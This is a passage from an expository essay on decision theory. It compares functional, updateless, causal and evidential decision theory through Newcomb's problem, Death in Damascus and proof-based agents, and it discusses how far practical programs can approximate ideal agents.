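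Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. Having them would make his life miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having children. In the published formula, however, the agent changes the FDT algorithm's output only for a particular set of beliefs and a particular graph. The father presumably had different beliefs, so his choice changes only if the graph has an arrow from that output to his choice, and there is no rule for deciding whether it should.

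Schwarz suggests that the agent avoid the impossible supposition by supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses A here". This is possible, because some agents do choose A. But an agent program that has its own source code knows which kind of agent it is. If it keeps this knowledge, the supposition contradicts what follows from its code, so the suggestion only helps an agent that can treat its code as uncertain.

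### Programs that are similar but not the same

A critic writing in 2026 argues that these gaps leave FDT without a verdict in almost every case. In Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, the agent has to know what a different algorithm would return if the agent's own algorithm returned an output it cannot return. The critic thinks this question has no answer.

The obvious repair is to ask what the agent would expect if it learned that its algorithm takes one box. The critic objects that this turns FDT into a form of evidential decision theory. Suppose that a gene makes people more likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that its algorithm takes one box would be evidence that the agent lacks the gene, so the repaired theory recommends one box. FDT is supposed to recommend both, because the prediction does not depend on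 the decision. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't solve the problem, since the predictor could use a program to read the gene.

Proof can separate some of these cases. One reply describes two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Their programs are written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. Translating between the languages provably never changes what a program does, and swapping the words "red" and "blue" throughout the record of a run gives another valid record. Before knowing its own choice, each player can therefore prove that the other makes the same one. The gene has no such connection with the agent's choice.

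The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related puzzle about two calculators that always show the same number with opposite signs. It is hard to say whether they run the same algorithm, but an agent that reasons by proof doesn't need to decide whether they do, because it can prove that one shows 7336 exactly when the other shows −7336.

Such proofs don't cover many of the cases that interest FDT's supporters. No proof connects an agent's choice with that of a brother who thinks much as it does, or with a forecast that is right 99% of the time for unknown reasons. The charge of being undefined applies to FDT as published and to the "mathematical intuition" subroutine in Dai's original UDT. It does not apply to modal UDT or the proof-based algorithm of 2015, which are fully defined once the agent and the world are written down. Soares and Fallenstein themselves say it is unclear whether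 a satisfactory general method for reasoning about logically impossible choices exists.

### Gaps in the older theories

Causal decision theory also needs a graph that nobody has explained how to construct. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this graph must have a single node for the agent's action, but an accurate description of a machine contains only transistors or smaller parts, and an agent may run on several machines at once. They accept that UDT's graph is much harder to construct, because it must also separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out.

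Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that a causal reasoner imagines impossible things too, because it changes the physical action while holding the output of the decision function fixed. Schwarz denies this. He says that when we ask what would happen if somebody took one box, we also imagine that their decision function recommends taking one box.

Causal decision theory has another way to avoid supposing something impossible when the agent is a program. A program that returns 1 cannot return 2, but a machine running it could, for example if a cosmic ray caused a fault. A causal agent can therefore suppose that its machine returns 2. FDT has to suppose that the program itself returns 2, because a fault in one machine would not change what a copy does elsewhere.

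Evidential decision theory also has a gap when an agent is certain that it won't take some action. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent ignores that action. Schwarz replies that many writers, including Hájek, have argued that conditional probabilities can exist even when the condition has probability zero.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses a case where causal decision theory has trouble reaching a verdict. Death, who predicts perfectly, tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He chose the city yesterday by predicting where she would be, and he can't change it. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, then staying is worth $100 to her and fleeing $899. But as she becomes surer that she will flee, staying looks better.

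Joyce would have the agent revise her forecast of her own action until the two options are equally good, which happens when the probability of staying is 0.5005. She may then choose either. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks that at that point the theory determines only what she should believe. So a causal agent may also have to find a fixed point of its own predictions, and may still have no unique answer. An FDT agent that takes Death's forecast to depend on its decision has an easier choice, because it dies either way and saves a dollar by staying.

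### What a practical program could approximate

Ordinary expected-utility maximisation already requires a great deal of computation. Suppose an agent knows its environment exactly, has two actions, may receive any of four observations at each step, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. To account for at least 99.5% of the total value, it has to look 51 steps ahead. There are about 10^46 possible sequences of actions and observations of that length, so an agent that checked them all would never finish in practice, whichever decision theory it followed.

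Soares and Fallenstein excuse the halting oracle in their 2015 algorithm because the algorithm is meant to define the best action, not to be run. They think a definition should come first because it is hard to justify confidence in a practical method for making good decisions without one.

Their algorithm even meets Leike's condition for an ideal. A program can search all proofs of up to n symbols and return the first action the algorithm would accept based on those proofs. As n grows, the answers eventually settle on the action that the oracle would give, although there is no general way to tell when they have settled. So the algorithm can be approximated even though it relies on an oracle.

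An ideal can still be a poor standard if it depends on arbitrary choices, and this problem affects ordinary agents too. Leike describes two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. The action that earns 1 in one environment earns 0 in the other, so no policy does well in both, and the best policy depends on how likely the agent thinks each environment is. With sufficiently bad starting beliefs, AIXI correctly predicts only a third of the digits in a binary sequence, while random guessing would get half right. Leike concludes that AIXI is optimal only relative to its starting beliefs.

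UDT has a further difficulty because the world program calls the agent. Replacing an ideal UDT agent with a practical one also changes what predictors and copies do, so the ideal agent's action may not be the best one for its replacement. In chess, by contrast, the best move in a position is the same whichever program is searching for it.

As with the program that always returns Low, the 2015 algorithm can identify the wrong action as best whenever PA proves that the program being evaluated does not take that action. PA can prove what any ordinary program that takes no input and halts will output, so this error can arise for every action except the one the program takes. The definition works for the ideal agent itself, but it can't serve as a standard for programs people could build.

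Yudkowsky and Soares expect practical versions of the three theories to have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses relative to one another as the ideal versions. They don't prove this, and "Agent simulates predictor" gives some reason for doubt. In that problem, an agent that can search through a large number of proofs ends up taking both boxes.

A designer could instead judge programs by substituting each one for agent() and comparing the resulting utilities. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs agent2(), this method favours taking both boxes, for the same reason that replacing the calls to agent() with a constant does. To favour taking one box, the designer must also replace agent2(). That requires a rule for which other programs must change along with agent(), and FDT does not yet include one.
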